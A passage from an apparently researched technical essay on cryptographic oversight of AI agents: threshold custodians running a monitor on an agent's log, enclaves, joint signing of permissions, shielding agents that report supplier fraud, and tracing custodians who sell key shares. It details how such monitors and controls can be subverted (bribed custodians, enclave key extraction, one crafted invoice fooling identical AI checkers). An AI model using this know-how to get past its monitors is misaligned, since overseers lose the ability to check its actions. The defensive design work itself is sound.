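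The company could also run the language model on fewer records. Checking whether an invoice exceeds the agreed price takes one multiplication and one comparison, which custodians can do on shares with very little computation. If this check and a few like it singled out 15 of the 300 records for LLaMA-7B, moving the keys would cost about $160 a day instead of $3,200. The custodians would learn which records went to the language model, so the company should include some at random. If a supplier stayed just below the limits of the simple checks, the language model would check its records only when they were selected at random.

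Waiting matters less if the custodians check many records together, because all the records in a batch share the same rounds. With a network delay of 60 milliseconds, running BERT-base would involve 67 seconds of waiting for one record and about as long for a batch of fifty. Batching suits a log that the custodians review at night. A parts supplier can probably wait a minute or so for a payment that needs the monitor's approval, but an agent that had to wait that long at every step would be of little use.

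### Matching irises on shares

World, an identity project, runs multiparty computation at a much larger scale, but for a much simpler task. It photographs people's irises and uses the computation to check that nobody registers twice. World had nearly 18 million users in March 2026, according to company figures in The Next Web's *Austrian startup TACEO launches a network that runs sensitive computation*.

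The system turns each iris into a long string of bits and marks the parts that an eyelid or eyelash covers. *Private Iris Recognition with High-Performance FHE* (Ha, Hanrot and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system compares two strings. Every visible bit becomes +1 or −1, and every covered bit becomes 0. The system then multiplies the strings position by position and adds up the products. For example, (+1, −1, −1, +1, 0) and (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) give 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, which is three agreements minus one disagreement among the four positions visible in both. Two different eyes agree at about half the visible positions, so their total is close to zero, while two pictures of the same eye give a high total.

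Custodians can do this efficiently on shares because they can add up all the products for a pair of irises before exchanging anything. They then only have to compare the result with a cutoff, whereas a language model puts every text through dozens of layers of such operations.

Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists the machines' operators as Nethermind, a blockchain company, and three universities: Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, KAIST in South Korea, and Berkeley. Neither the foundation behind World nor Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it, runs any of the machines. Ha and colleagues describe a design with three parties, any two of which could reconstruct the data, so the four organisations may not each hold a separate share. Each party's node has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

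Published figures for the system's speed vary. World claims 50 million comparisons per second, while Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives the figure as "up to" 50 million. Ha and colleagues write that an earlier version compared 32 people with about 4.2 million stored irises in roughly 2 seconds, or 67 million pairs per second. The system tries each new iris in 31 slightly rotated positions because people tilt their heads, so counting every position separately gives about 2 billion comparisons per second. The current version also hides eyelid information and reveals only whether there was a match. This extra work may explain why World's figure is lower than 67 million.

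The 2-second result also assumes an exceptionally fast connection of more than 3 terabits per second. Each party transferred 81 gigabytes in just over 40 rounds. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer alone would take more than a minute, while a 60-millisecond delay in each of 40 rounds would add only 2.4 seconds. Bandwidth is therefore the main constraint for iris matching between distant custodians, whereas most of the time running a language model goes to waiting for replies.

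Ha and colleagues object that such a fast connection requires all three parties' machines to be in one place, which makes collusion easier. They propose keeping the iris data encrypted throughout and splitting only the decryption key. Fully homomorphic encryption makes this possible because it lets a computer calculate with numbers while they stay encrypted. Anyone could then do the matching, and the custodians would only have to decrypt the result, which takes two or three rounds and a few hundred kilobytes each.

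Most of the paper's authors work for Cryptolab, which develops this kind of encryption. They estimate from tests that eight consumer GPUs could compare 32 eyes with about 115,000 stored irises in 1.8 seconds. That is about 2 million pairs per second, or 3 percent of the rate they give for World's system, on GPUs that cost far less. The approach still looks too slow for a language model. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* estimates that homomorphic encryption takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computing as multiparty computation, or more.

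The purchasing company could use iris-style matching to look for duplicate invoices. Checking 300 new invoices against 100,000 old ones would take 30 million comparisons. At World's claimed speed, that is less than a second of work, and a much smaller system could do it overnight. Larger archives might need a shortcut. Inversed Tech's *MPCv3 HNSW Specification Document* describes a design for World in which the custodians follow links between similar irises instead of comparing a new one with all the others. This takes far fewer comparisons but occasionally misses a match, which could let a dishonest supplier get paid twice for the same invoice.

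### Separate custodians in one building

Custodians who want short delays have to put their machines close together, and software written for distant machines won't make full use of the shorter distance. In the experiments in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, two semi-honest servers connected directly by cable multiplied a secret 1,024-by-1,024 matrix by a secret list of 1,024 numbers. The baseline was an ordinary connection that carried 10 gigabits per second with a delay of about 0.8 milliseconds. The faster connection carried 200 gigabits per second with a delay of about 0.001 milliseconds.

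The results differed between two kinds of multiparty computation. In the first test, one server encrypted the whole calculation as a circuit and the other evaluated it. This method needs few rounds of communication but sends a lot of data. Replacing the network card hardly helped, but letting the program bypass the operating system when sending data and rewriting other slow parts together made it about 4.5 times faster.

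The second test used secret sharing, which takes many rounds of communication. The first attempt to bypass the operating system made the program about four times slower, because the new code collected data into large batches while the other server waited. A redesign that sent each piece immediately made the program about ten times faster than the original.

Neither test involved a language model, so a monitor might gain less. The researchers estimate "optimistically" that moving from a long-distance network to a fast local one could speed up such computations a thousandfold. This estimate combines earlier results, their own tenfold gain and a further gain they expect from using many processor cores.

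The same paper proposes ways to bring machines together without giving one organisation control over all of them. Large cloud companies could build small data centres in the same city block, each with its own staff and locks. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, and 200 metres of cable add about a thousandth of a millisecond of delay. The companies could also rent these machines to customers, who would send each company one share of their data. The researchers knew of no such service.

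The third arrangement is available now. Some data centres rent out space, power and network connections to customers who bring their own servers. The cloud provider, the evaluator and the regulator could each install a server in one of these buildings and connect them by cable. The building's owner wouldn't have their passwords, but it would have physical access to all three machines and could attach a device that reads their memory. To prevent this, the paper suggests guards hired separately by each custodian, or cages that erase a server's memory when someone opens them, though nobody had yet designed such cages for this purpose.

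Putting the servers in one building also puts them under one jurisdiction. Police with a single search warrant could seize all three, and the company would lose the protection it gained by choosing custodians in different countries. The company could limit the damage by moving only the monitor's servers into the shared building and leaving the key shares and the sealed log where they are. Each server would receive its shares for a day's checks and erase them once the audit office had the verdicts, so a raid would expose at most one day's activity.

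### The price of trusting a chip maker

An enclave avoids almost all of this overhead. The gateway encrypts the agent's activity for an enclave, which decrypts it, runs the monitor and sends the verdict to the audit office. Nvidia's H100 can run a language model in this kind of protected mode, and the slowdown was mostly below 10 percent in benchmarks from 2024 and 2025. Checking 300 records a day would still cost less than a cent in computing time, though renting the machine around the clock would cost more. The company could also use a much larger model than multiparty computation allows, and let it reason in writing before giving its verdict.

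As with any single enclave, the weakness is that one machine holds the whole log in plaintext. Many attacks on enclaves use side channels, clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* expresses doubt that modern processors can be completely free of them. Whoever hosts the enclave is in the best position to exploit side channels.

Physical access makes an attack easier still. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. On Intel machines, they extracted the secret keys that enclaves use to prove which program they are running. A host with such a key could convince the gateway that an unprotected machine was a genuine enclave, and read everything the gateway sent. On AMD machines, which hold those keys in a separate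 secure processor, the researchers instead recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected machine.

If the purchasing company chooses an enclave, it should therefore not run the enclave on the cloud provider's premises just because the GPUs are there. The regulator would be a better host if it can operate the machine, since it has less to gain from the content and already has legal duties of confidentiality. The company would then depend on one institution and one chip maker.

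It can also combine the two methods. If each custodian runs its part of the multiparty computation inside its own enclave, a dishonest employee has to break the enclave to get that custodian's share, and still needs a second share to read anything. The custodians can use enclaves from different manufacturers, as Signal does for its backups. Enclaves would probably add little to the running time of a computation that is already hundreds of times slower than on plaintext. They would also let each custodian check that the others are running the agreed program, which makes the semi-honest assumption behind the fastest protocols easier to accept.

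## Signing verdicts and permissions jointly

An outsider often has to act on the custodians' decision. The purchasing company's bank, for example, should change a supplier's account details only if enough custodians agree. With a threshold scheme, the bank can confirm this by verifying a single signature, which no custodian can produce alone. Signing jointly takes a fraction of a second, far less time than running a monitor on shares.

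### From four commitments to one signature

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method based on Schnorr signatures. As in the proofs on TRIP's paper credentials, the answer in a Schnorr signature is a random number plus the product of the challenge and the secret key. The signature's challenge is a hash of the commitment, the public key and the message, so the answer is valid only for that message.

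The custodians should create a separate key for signing, but this section reuses the small numbers from the decryption example. The joint secret key is 6, the public key is 18, and the provider, evaluator and regulator hold the shares 9, 1 and 4. Suppose the evaluator and the regulator sign.

In the first round, each custodian picks two random numbers and publishes 2 raised to each of them, modulo 23. The evaluator picks 2 and 3 and publishes 4 and 8. The regulator picks 5 and 1 and publishes 9 and 2. A coordinator, who needs no secrets, sends both custodians the message and all four commitments.

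In the second round, each custodian hashes the message, the public key and the commitments to get a binding factor for each signer. Suppose the factors are 2 for the evaluator and 5 for the regulator. Each custodian multiplies its second random number by its factor and adds the first. Anyone can compute the matching joint commitment from the published values: (4 × 8²) × (9 × 2⁵) = 13 modulo 23. If the challenge is 2, the custodians compute these partial signatures modulo 11:

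| | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Combined random number | 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 | 5 + 5 × 1 = 10 |
| Key share | 1 | 4 |
| Interpolation factor | 3 | 9 |
| Partial signature | 8 + 2 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 10 + 2 × 9 × 4 = 5 |

The coordinator adds 3 and 5 and publishes the signature (13, 8). The bank checks that 2⁸ and 13 × 18² are equal modulo 23 (both are 3). It would make the same check if one person had signed with the whole key, so it can't tell which custodians took part. One version of FROST produces signatures that pass verification in ordinary software for Ed25519, a common signature standard.

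The binding factors tie each partial signature to one message and one set of commitments. Without them, a dishonest custodian who took part in many signings at once could combine the results into a signature on a message nobody had approved.

Each custodian must also delete its random numbers after one use. Three partial signatures made with the same pair would usually give an observer enough equations to calculate the custodian's key share. A custodian that restores its server from a backup must therefore discard any random numbers in the backup.

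If the regulator sends a false partial signature, the coordinator can identify it by checking each partial signature separately. But the signing attempt still fails, and the coordinator has to start again with the provider in the regulator's place. A separate protocol called ROAST manages these restarts.

The finished signature doesn't show which custodians approved a request, and the company may later want to know who approved a bad one. Each custodian should therefore keep its own signed record of what it saw and decided.

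### Speed and standards

In benchmarks published by the Zcash Foundation, which employs two of the people who specified FROST, each signer's computation in a small group takes well under a millisecond. Nearly all the signing time is network delay. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, the two rounds of signing take 0.12 seconds, and running BERT-base on shares would take about 600 times as long. Between Frankfurt and California, signing takes about 0.3 seconds. Each custodian sends about 100 bytes to sign.

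The commitments don't depend on the message, so custodians could exchange a stock of them in advance and then need only one round per request. Connolly and colleagues leave single-round variants out of their specification. Removing a round makes little difference if a person at each custodian has to read the request.

FROST's specification is informational, not an official internet standard. NIST issued its first call for threshold schemes in early 2026, requesting designs and code that others can analyse. The call covers threshold versions of NIST's own signature methods and may lead to recommendations, but as of 2026 NIST had no standard for threshold signing.

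A large quantum computer could forge FROST signatures, just as it could forge ordinary Schnorr signatures. NIST standardised two replacements in 2024, both harder to split among custodians. In ML-DSA, the signer also combines a random number with the secret key, but must discard any result that is too large, because it could reveal something about the key. At the lowest security level, a signature takes about four attempts on average. A single signer can discard the failures privately, but custodians must check whether their combined result is too large without showing it to one another.

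Researchers have designed protocols that let small groups produce ordinary ML-DSA signatures, including one for up to six signers. The other replacement, SLH-DSA, consists almost entirely of hash computations, which are slow to run on shares.

The company can probably use FROST for a permission that the bank acts on within the hour. But it should add a post-quantum signature to a record that must serve as evidence decades from now, even if each custodian has to sign separately.

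### A signed verdict is a receipt

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, which suits a permission because the bank has to rely on it. But if the custodians sign a verdict of "no alarm", a bribed employee in the audit office can give the signed verdict to the supplier as proof that the agent kept quiet.

Only the audit office needs to trust the verdict, so each custodian can send its share of the verdict with a tag. The tag is a short code computed from the share and a secret key that the custodian and the audit office both hold. The audit office uses the tag to check that nobody changed the share on the way. Like a designated-verifier proof, the tag doesn't convince the supplier.

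A court wouldn't be convinced either. If the company needs evidence for a lawsuit, the custodians can open the log entry behind the verdict under their usual rule.

### Credential shares from separate checkers

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes joint permission for agents that act across company boundaries. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, would register every AI agent to a person or company that answers for it. Before each action, a checker outside the agent, called a legal interlock, would compare the action with machine-readable contracts and policies. The interlock could allow the action, deny it, or refer it to a responsible person or another part of the system.

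For most dealings between two companies, each company's checker decides for its own side, and the system compares their signed records afterwards. The companies can also choose in advance which classes of action need joint permission. For those actions, each named checker releases its share of a credential only if it allows the action, and the action goes ahead once enough shares are combined. FROST would be one way to combine them. Blycha and colleagues suggest requiring both a commander and a legal officer to approve certain military engagements, or both a buyer's and a seller's checkers to approve a payment.

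The second example wouldn't help the purchasing company much, since the supplier's checker has no reason to reject the supplier's own padded invoice. The second share should come from an organisation that gains nothing from the payment.

A completed joint action proves only that someone used enough credential shares. Blycha and colleagues argue that it proves the required number of responsible parties allowed the action, but a thief could have stolen the shares, or the checkers could have run the same faulty software.

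AULA's protections are still claims about its design. The paper calls for a formal specification and a threat model, which would have to cover companies that collude by having their checkers submit matching false records. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls were under way, and measurements of the delay it adds were still to come.

The paper also cites completed experiments by other researchers, who put a fixed layer of rules between users and language models. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved all four models tested. This result supports keeping rules outside the model, but the experiments did not test joint permission between separate organisations.

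### Who could have stopped the harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines what it means for several agents to oversee one another. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way there, it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A procedure has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome.

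Under this definition, the purchasing company's 2-of-3 rule has a weakness. Suppose the three custodians vote in turn on a fraudulent change of bank details, and the provider and then the evaluator approve it. The provider could not have prevented the fraud alone, because the other two could still have approved it. The evaluator could not have prevented it either, because the regulator's approval would have been enough after the provider's. By the regulator's turn, the change already had the two approvals it needed. Nobody is responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense, so the procedure lacks even 1-oversight. If all three must approve, each could have stopped the fraud by refusing, and the procedure has 3-oversight.

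Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions among agents achieves k-oversight, then so does some division among just k agents. They also give an algorithm that finds such a division or shows that none exists, and its running time grows manageably with the size of the procedure.

For the three votes above, their method finds a division with 2-oversight. One organisation casts the first vote, and also casts the second if it refused on the first. Another organisation casts the remaining votes. Either organisation can block the change alone, so the rule effectively becomes 2-of-2.

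A custodian's power to block is less dangerous for permissions than for reports. A custodian that refuses to open a report does what the supplier wants, while one that refuses to approve a change of bank details usually causes only a delay. Losing a share of the signing key is also less serious, because the custodians can create a new key and the old signatures remain valid. The company could therefore require all three custodians to sign rare, dangerous permissions and keep the 2-of-3 rule for opening reports.

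Mohsen and Naumov suggest using k-oversight to design systems of several AI agents, but their paper is purely mathematical and they don't test the idea on any such system. Their model also assumes that agents can choose their moves according to what has already happened, but a custodian with the power to refuse a fraudulent request still needs to recognise the fraud.

### Several approvers and one display

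In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve transfers from the wallet, and they all relied on the same display, supplied by an outside wallet company. The display showed a routine transfer, but the request they approved gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The signatures were valid, and additional approvers looking at the same display would probably have signed too. A joint signature shows that enough key holders agreed to sign a message, but not that they understood it or had accurate information about it.

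Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they sign, so that nobody can use them to sign arbitrary messages. They mention that a signer might demand the original messages instead of accepting a hash of them. The company's custodians should likewise insist on seeing the full request and compute its hash themselves.

The custodians also need separate evidence. If an agent asks to change a supplier's bank details, the provider could read the request in the gateway's log, the evaluator could call the supplier on the number in the original contract, and the regulator could ask the bank for the name on the new account. Each custodian should display the request with software from a different maker and compare it with its own evidence before signing.

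Separately administered checkers, as in AULA, can still make the same mistake if they run the same program on the same data. If the checkers are copies of one AI model, a single cleverly worded invoice may deceive them all. Using different models would help, but giving the checkers different documents seems more important.

People may also approve without looking, as election trustees who merely press buttons tend to do. Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA would record who gave such an approval but would not prevent it.

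### When an alarm identifies the informant

A correct verdict can still expose the agent that reported, for instance if an inquiry opens the morning after the report. AULA could make this worse because the buyer and supplier would keep matching records of their dealings, so the supplier might learn immediately that the buyer's checker had refused a payment.

Voting schemes face a similar problem when they publish totals. They depend on adversarial uncertainty, the assumption that a coercer knows too little about everyone else's behaviour to learn anything useful from the totals. In *Achieving Meaningful Efficiency in Coercion-Resistant, Verifiable Internet Voting*, Spycher, Koenig and colleagues doubt that this assumption protects voters who use fake credentials.

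In the scheme by Juels and colleagues, the public can see how many ballots the talliers discard. A coercer could demand a voter's credential, vote with it, and promise to pay her only if the talliers discard no more than three ballots. If the credential is fake, the coercer's ballot adds one to the number discarded.

The coercer's threat can work even if the coercer doesn't know how many discarded ballots to expect. The voter doesn't know either, and she may obey for fear that using a fake credential would push the count over the limit. A low limit is also plausible, because few people have a reason to use fake credentials if everyone believes that coercion doesn't work.

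Spycher and colleagues measure a coercer's power by δ, the probability that the coercer is satisfied if the voter obeys, minus the probability that the coercer is satisfied if she secretly disobeys. If a vote-buyer offers $100 and δ is 0.3, obeying earns the voter $30 more on average than disobeying.

### How batch size changes the supplier's confidence

The audit office can apply the same measure to its inquiries. It can collect several agents' reports, each concerning a different supplier, and open them together. If any report contains an alarm, the office asks every supplier in the batch for documents. The supplier pays the operator only if no such request arrives.

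The table assumes that each of the other reports has an independent 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, and that the supplier initially thinks the operator is as likely to have reported as not.

| Reports in the batch | Chance of an inquiry if the operator obeyed | Supplier's confidence, after an inquiry, that the operator reported | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 37% | 73% | 0.63 |
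| 20 | 62% | 62% | 0.38 |
| 50 | 92% | 52% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 0.01 |

An inquiry proves that the operator disobeyed if the batch size is one, but the supplier learns almost nothing from it if the batch size is 50. With the larger batch, an obedient operator would also collect the bribe only about 8 percent of the time, which makes obeying much less attractive. But the audit office would have to ask 50 suppliers for documents in almost every batch, which is a lot of work.

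A batch also protects less if the supplier knows what is in it. If the supplier has bribed or can observe the operators behind eight of the other nine reports, and knows those reports are clean, the batch of ten is effectively a batch of two and δ rises to 0.95. The audit office should therefore mix reports from parts of the company that have little to do with one another.

Repeated reports are harder to hide. If the operator reports in ten successive batches of ten, the supplier receives ten requests for documents. An obedient operator would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing such a run. With batches of 50, that chance would be about 43 percent, so the supplier would learn little from the requests.

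### Random inquiries and delays

Some inquiries can't cover a whole batch, such as a visit to one supplier's warehouse. The audit office can hide the reason for such a visit by also visiting suppliers at random. If a report leads to a visit within a month with probability a, and a supplier nobody reported gets a visit with probability r, then δ for that month is a − r. When every report leads to a visit within the month and 20 percent of the other suppliers get one, δ is still 0.8.

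A random delay also helps. If only half of the reports lead to a visit in the same month, δ falls to 0.3. A fixed delay would be much less useful, because a supplier that knew about a four-week wait could count back four weeks.

The supplier could wait a year before paying the bribe, by which time every report would have led to a visit. But with random visits continuing at 20 percent a month, a supplier nobody reported would also have a 93 percent chance of at least one visit, so δ over the year would be only about 0.07.

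If each padded invoice costs the company €500 and one arrives each week, a month's delay costs about €2,000.

The company can't delay its response to a request that would cause irreversible harm, such as a fraudulent change of bank details, because it has to refuse before the change takes effect. It can make the refusal less revealing by holding every request of that kind for two days and asking for further documents in randomly chosen legitimate cases. The supplier then couldn't infer from a request for documents alone that the agent had raised an alarm.

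## Deterring and tracing collusion among custodians

Custodians who pool their shares in private leave no trace for an auditor to find. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever divided the secret could detect this only by listening in on the custodians' conversations, and would still struggle to prove it to a judge. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) finds the same weakness in services that keep auction bids or harassment allegations sealed until an agreed condition is met.

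Colluding custodians don't have to trust each other. They can enter their shares into a multiparty computation that reveals only the answer they want, such as whether a report names a particular supplier. Neither learns the other's share or the full report, so neither has anything to show a judge. An enclave can serve the same purpose. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform that locks private keys in enclaves that enforce rules on their use, which undermines the usual assumption that one person controls a private key. A dishonest custodian could presumably do something similar with its share and sell decryptions one at a time.

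### What a share costs

Suppose a custodian would lose $10 million if caught selling its share. If it cares only about money, it will sell when the bribe exceeds that loss multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a 20 percent chance, the supplier has to offer more than $2 million. With no chance of detection, almost any bribe is enough.

| Chance of getting caught | 0% | 1% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
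| Lowest bribe for one custodian | Almost nothing | $100,000 | $2 million | $5 million |
| Lowest total for two custodians | Almost nothing | $200,000 | $4 million | $10 million |

The table assumes the custodian keeps the bribe even when caught. If a court also took the bribe away, the figure for the 20 percent case would rise to $2.5 million.

A supplier that pads one invoice a week by €500 makes about €26,000 a year from it, so even a 1 percent chance of detection would make two shares too expensive to buy. An AI developer that wants to hide a report about its own model may have far more at stake. A custodian also can't lose more than it owns. If an evaluator has only $1 million in assets, the price of its share at a 20 percent chance of detection is $200,000. The company could demand a $10 million deposit, but few small evaluators could then afford to be custodians.

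*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes how a buyer could bring the chance of detection close to zero. The buyer advertises online, offering $100 for each share of a client's secret, and asks for the shares in a disguised form, perhaps encrypted so that only the buyer's program can use them. Bob, who owns one of the servers, realises that the client could have computed the same disguised value herself, so it would prove nothing against him in court. He also reasons that the buyer would learn nothing if he were the only seller, and that he would miss out on $100 if many others sold and he did not.

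Even an undisguised share may not identify its seller. Boneh, Partap and Rotem observe in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that any t custodians who share a key can work out everyone else's shares. In the earlier example, the provider holds 9 and the evaluator holds 1. Together they can compute the regulator's 4. They can then sell the supplier the 9 and the 4, leaving the audit office to suspect the regulator.

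The published check values make the sale easier. Without them, the evaluator could sell the supplier a false share, say 2, which combines with the provider's 9 to give the key 5 instead of 6. The supplier would discover that the key was wrong, because 2⁵ doesn't match the public key, but not which custodian had cheated. With the check values, the supplier computes 2² = 4, sees that the evaluator's share should give 2, and refuses to pay. Hiding the check values from the public would help only until one custodian leaked them.

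### A puzzle that one machine has to solve

The scheme by Dziembowski and colleagues makes colluders produce evidence against themselves when they open a secret. It relies on hashes, which an ordinary machine can compute by the billion but custodians compute very slowly under multiparty computation.

In a small example, the provider and the evaluator must both help to open the agent's report. The provider picks a random string, 1001, and the evaluator picks 0011. Writing a 1 wherever the strings differ gives 1010, which neither of them knows. The agent picks a short random number, 6. All three use MPC to compute the hash of 1010 followed by 6, and they publish the hash. The agent then masks its report with a value derived from 6 and gives the result to both custodians.

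To open the report, the custodians combine their strings into 1010, and one machine tries 1010 followed by 0, 1, 2 and so on until the hash matches the published one, in this case at 6. A real puzzle takes too many attempts to finish under MPC, so the custodians have to reveal the 1010 to someone's machine. Whoever runs that machine can send the 1010 and the 6 to a judge, who checks them with a single hash. The agent can't frame the custodians because it knows the 6 but not the 1010. Even if it works with one custodian, it can't frame the other because it still lacks the other's string.

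Colluders might guess one short number, so the full scheme uses many puzzles, for instance 128. The mask depends on all of them, and the judge needs a solution to any one.

The judge can be a smart contract, a program that a blockchain runs in public. It holds a deposit from each custodian and confiscates the deposits of those it finds guilty. Alternatively, the parties can post the evidence on a public noticeboard to damage the guilty custodians' reputations.

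For a threshold such as 2-of-3, the scheme combines Shamir's method with puzzles between pairs of custodians. With 128 puzzles per pair, three custodians and the agent would have to compute 1,152 hashes under MPC for every report. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) removed this burden from honest custodians. Their version also withstands colluders who use a trusted third party, such as their own smart contract.

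### How large the puzzle has to be

In the 2024 scheme, the designer must estimate how many hashes colluders could compute under MPC before the report is due to open. The puzzle must require at least eight times that many. The next table assumes, for illustration, that colluders compute 100,000 hashes a second under MPC, or a million after a tenfold improvement, and that the audit office opens reports on a GPU that computes ten billion a second.

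| The report must stay sealed for | One week | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to open it, if colluders manage 100,000 hashes a second | 48 seconds | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| Time to open it, if colluders manage a million | 8 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Snitching therefore works better for a report that the audit office will open on Friday than for one it may need in ten years. The designer also can't enlarge a puzzle after sealing the report. If MPC became a hundred times faster than the first row assumes, colluders could solve a one-year puzzle in about a month without leaving evidence.

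Enclaves seem a more immediate problem, though this is inferred from their speed, not from a published attack. A GPU in protected mode runs almost as fast as an ordinary one. Colluders who all trusted such a machine could have it solve the one-year puzzle in about 42 minutes and delete everything except the report. The designer could respond by opening reports with old Bitcoin mining hardware, which only computes hashes. A machine that computes ten trillion hashes a second could open a puzzle a thousand times larger in the same time. One protected GPU would then need 29 days to solve the puzzle, but thirty could do it in about a day.

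A solved puzzle is also useless as evidence if nobody reports it. Dziembowski and colleagues give the example of colluders who send everything to one leader, so only the leader can report the others. The supplier could be that leader and solve the puzzle itself. It would have little reason to confess, but it could use the evidence to blackmail the custodians for years. That risk might make them reluctant to sell.

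The scheme offers no protection if one person controls enough custodians to open the report, because that person has nobody to betray. It also stops working once the report has been opened legitimately, since a solved puzzle is no longer evidence that anyone broke the rules. The company couldn't simply apply the scheme to the key for its activity log, because the custodians use that key repeatedly without reconstructing it. The company would need a new set of puzzles for each report, or for each week's reports.

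The masked report could also become a receipt showing what the agent reported, although the paper doesn't discuss coercion of the sender. Suppose the supplier buys the masked report from one custodian and orders the operator to reveal the agent's random numbers. If the report is a one-digit code, the operator can quickly find false numbers that turn it into "nothing irregular". If it is a page of text, almost any false numbers produce gibberish, so the operator has to reveal the real ones or admit to hiding something. This is another reason to keep the agent's reports short and leave the details in the sealed log.

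### Testing a stolen decoder

Boneh and colleagues study threshold traitor tracing, which tries to identify custodians who have sold a decoder, a program that decrypts messages without their further help. The sellers can scramble the program so that nobody can find their key shares in it. The tracing method therefore sends the program test messages and examines its outputs, without relying on its code.

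In simplified form, the tester prepares messages that look normal but that certain key shares can't help decrypt. Suppose the provider and the regulator built the decoder under the 2-of-3 rule. It decrypts a normal message but fails on one for which the provider's share is useless, because it has only one working share left. Nobody could tell the two messages apart without the provider's share, so the decoder must contain that share.

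Many efficient tracing schemes can disable shares only in a fixed order. Once the decoder fails, further tests cannot identify any other custodians who sold their shares. This limits how much tracing can raise the price of a bribe. Suppose a decoder has a 20 percent chance of reaching the audit office, and tracing then identifies one seller, with each equally likely. If two shares are needed, each seller has a 10 percent chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million, so the supplier can buy both shares for $2 million. Raising the threshold to three doesn't increase the total, because each seller's risk falls to 6.7 percent. If tracing identified every seller, the total would be $4 million for two shares and $6 million for three.

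Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, show that with all existing techniques, the tester can identify close to *t* sellers, where *t* is the threshold, only if the encrypted messages grow. To catch *a* sellers, the message size has to grow at least in proportion to (*a* − 1)/(*t* − *a* + 1). With a threshold of 100, this ratio is about 1 for 50 sellers, 8 for 90 and 49 for 99. This growth matters for a blockchain with hundreds of custodians, but probably not for a company with three.

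Key and message lengths were already less of an obstacle by then. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents schemes in which both grow only with the logarithm of the number of custodians, but they don't solve the problem of finding every seller.

### When the buyer is a custodian

The original tracing model assumes that the buyer is an outsider. *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) argues that existing techniques are inherently vulnerable when the buyer is one of the custodians. This is probably because the decoder can include the buyer's own share. If the regulator buys a decoder made with its own share and the evaluator's, a test that finds only one share may point to the regulator. A whistleblower inside the regulator would then expose the regulator but not the evaluator that sold the decoder. The paper's remedy is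 to identify several colluders at once.

A custodian can also see the partial decryptions that others contribute to ordinary openings. Bormet and Othman (2026) warn in *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* that colluders could use these to evade tracing or frame honest custodians. Colluders could also sell a decoder that works only with partial decryptions from honest custodians. The paper's scheme resists these attacks and needs no trusted party to create the keys. The purchasing company can reduce the risk further by having custodians send their partial decryptions to the audit office over encrypted connections instead of posting them in public.

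A single dishonest custodian might still sell a useful decoder, one that contains its own share and works whenever the supplier adds a contribution from another custodian. The method in the 2024 tracing paper by Boneh and colleagues can trace such a decoder if it works with any sufficiently large set of contributions. If the decoder accepts only sets of exactly the right size, tracing is impossible in general, because a tester with a large group of custodians would almost never find a set that works. The tester can still confirm a suspicion about particular custodians, so with only three custodians, the audit office could test each in turn.

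Other schemes trace the shares themselves. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) considers servers that offer their shares for sale even though they are too few to open the secret. Goyal and colleagues introduced this kind of tracing. Their scheme creates each share through a joint computation, so the client doesn't know the share and can't frame the server. If the client obtains the material the buyer collected, she can produce evidence for a court. Their construction requires a threshold of at least four, so it wouldn't fit the company's 2-of-3 rule.

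The method extends to servers that compute on shares, which is what custodians do when they run a monitor. But the guaranteed chance of catching a seller falls roughly in proportion to the size of the computation. The guarantee might still be worth having for a check of one invoice price. It would be practically worthless for a language model, which performs billions of multiplications on even a short text.

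### One quiet decryption

All these tracing methods need something to examine, and Boneh and colleagues assume that a whistleblower hands over what the buyer purchased. They acknowledge that cautious sellers could offer an anonymous decryption service instead of supplying a decoder. The buyer would send in an encrypted message and get back its contents, and the sellers could shut the service down if they received a suspicious test message.

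They reply that buyers may not want such a service, because the sellers would read each message first. In financial markets, where someone might pay to see trades in advance, the sellers could use the information themselves instead of selling it.

That argument is much weaker for AI oversight. The purchasing company's supplier wants to know whether the agent reported it, and it loses little if two bribed custodians learn the answer first. It may also need only one answer. The provider and the evaluator could decrypt a single report and tell the supplier the result. There would then be no decoder to test, and the supplier would hold no share. Tracing therefore seems useful mainly against a coercer that wants continuing access, such as a developer that wants to read every report about its model.

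Goyal and colleagues describe tracing as a deterrent that can't provide foolproof security, but note that broadcasters have used it widely. Unlike a pirate who wants customers, a custodian who sells one verdict doesn't have to keep distributing a device or a signal.

### Proving that a key isn't locked away

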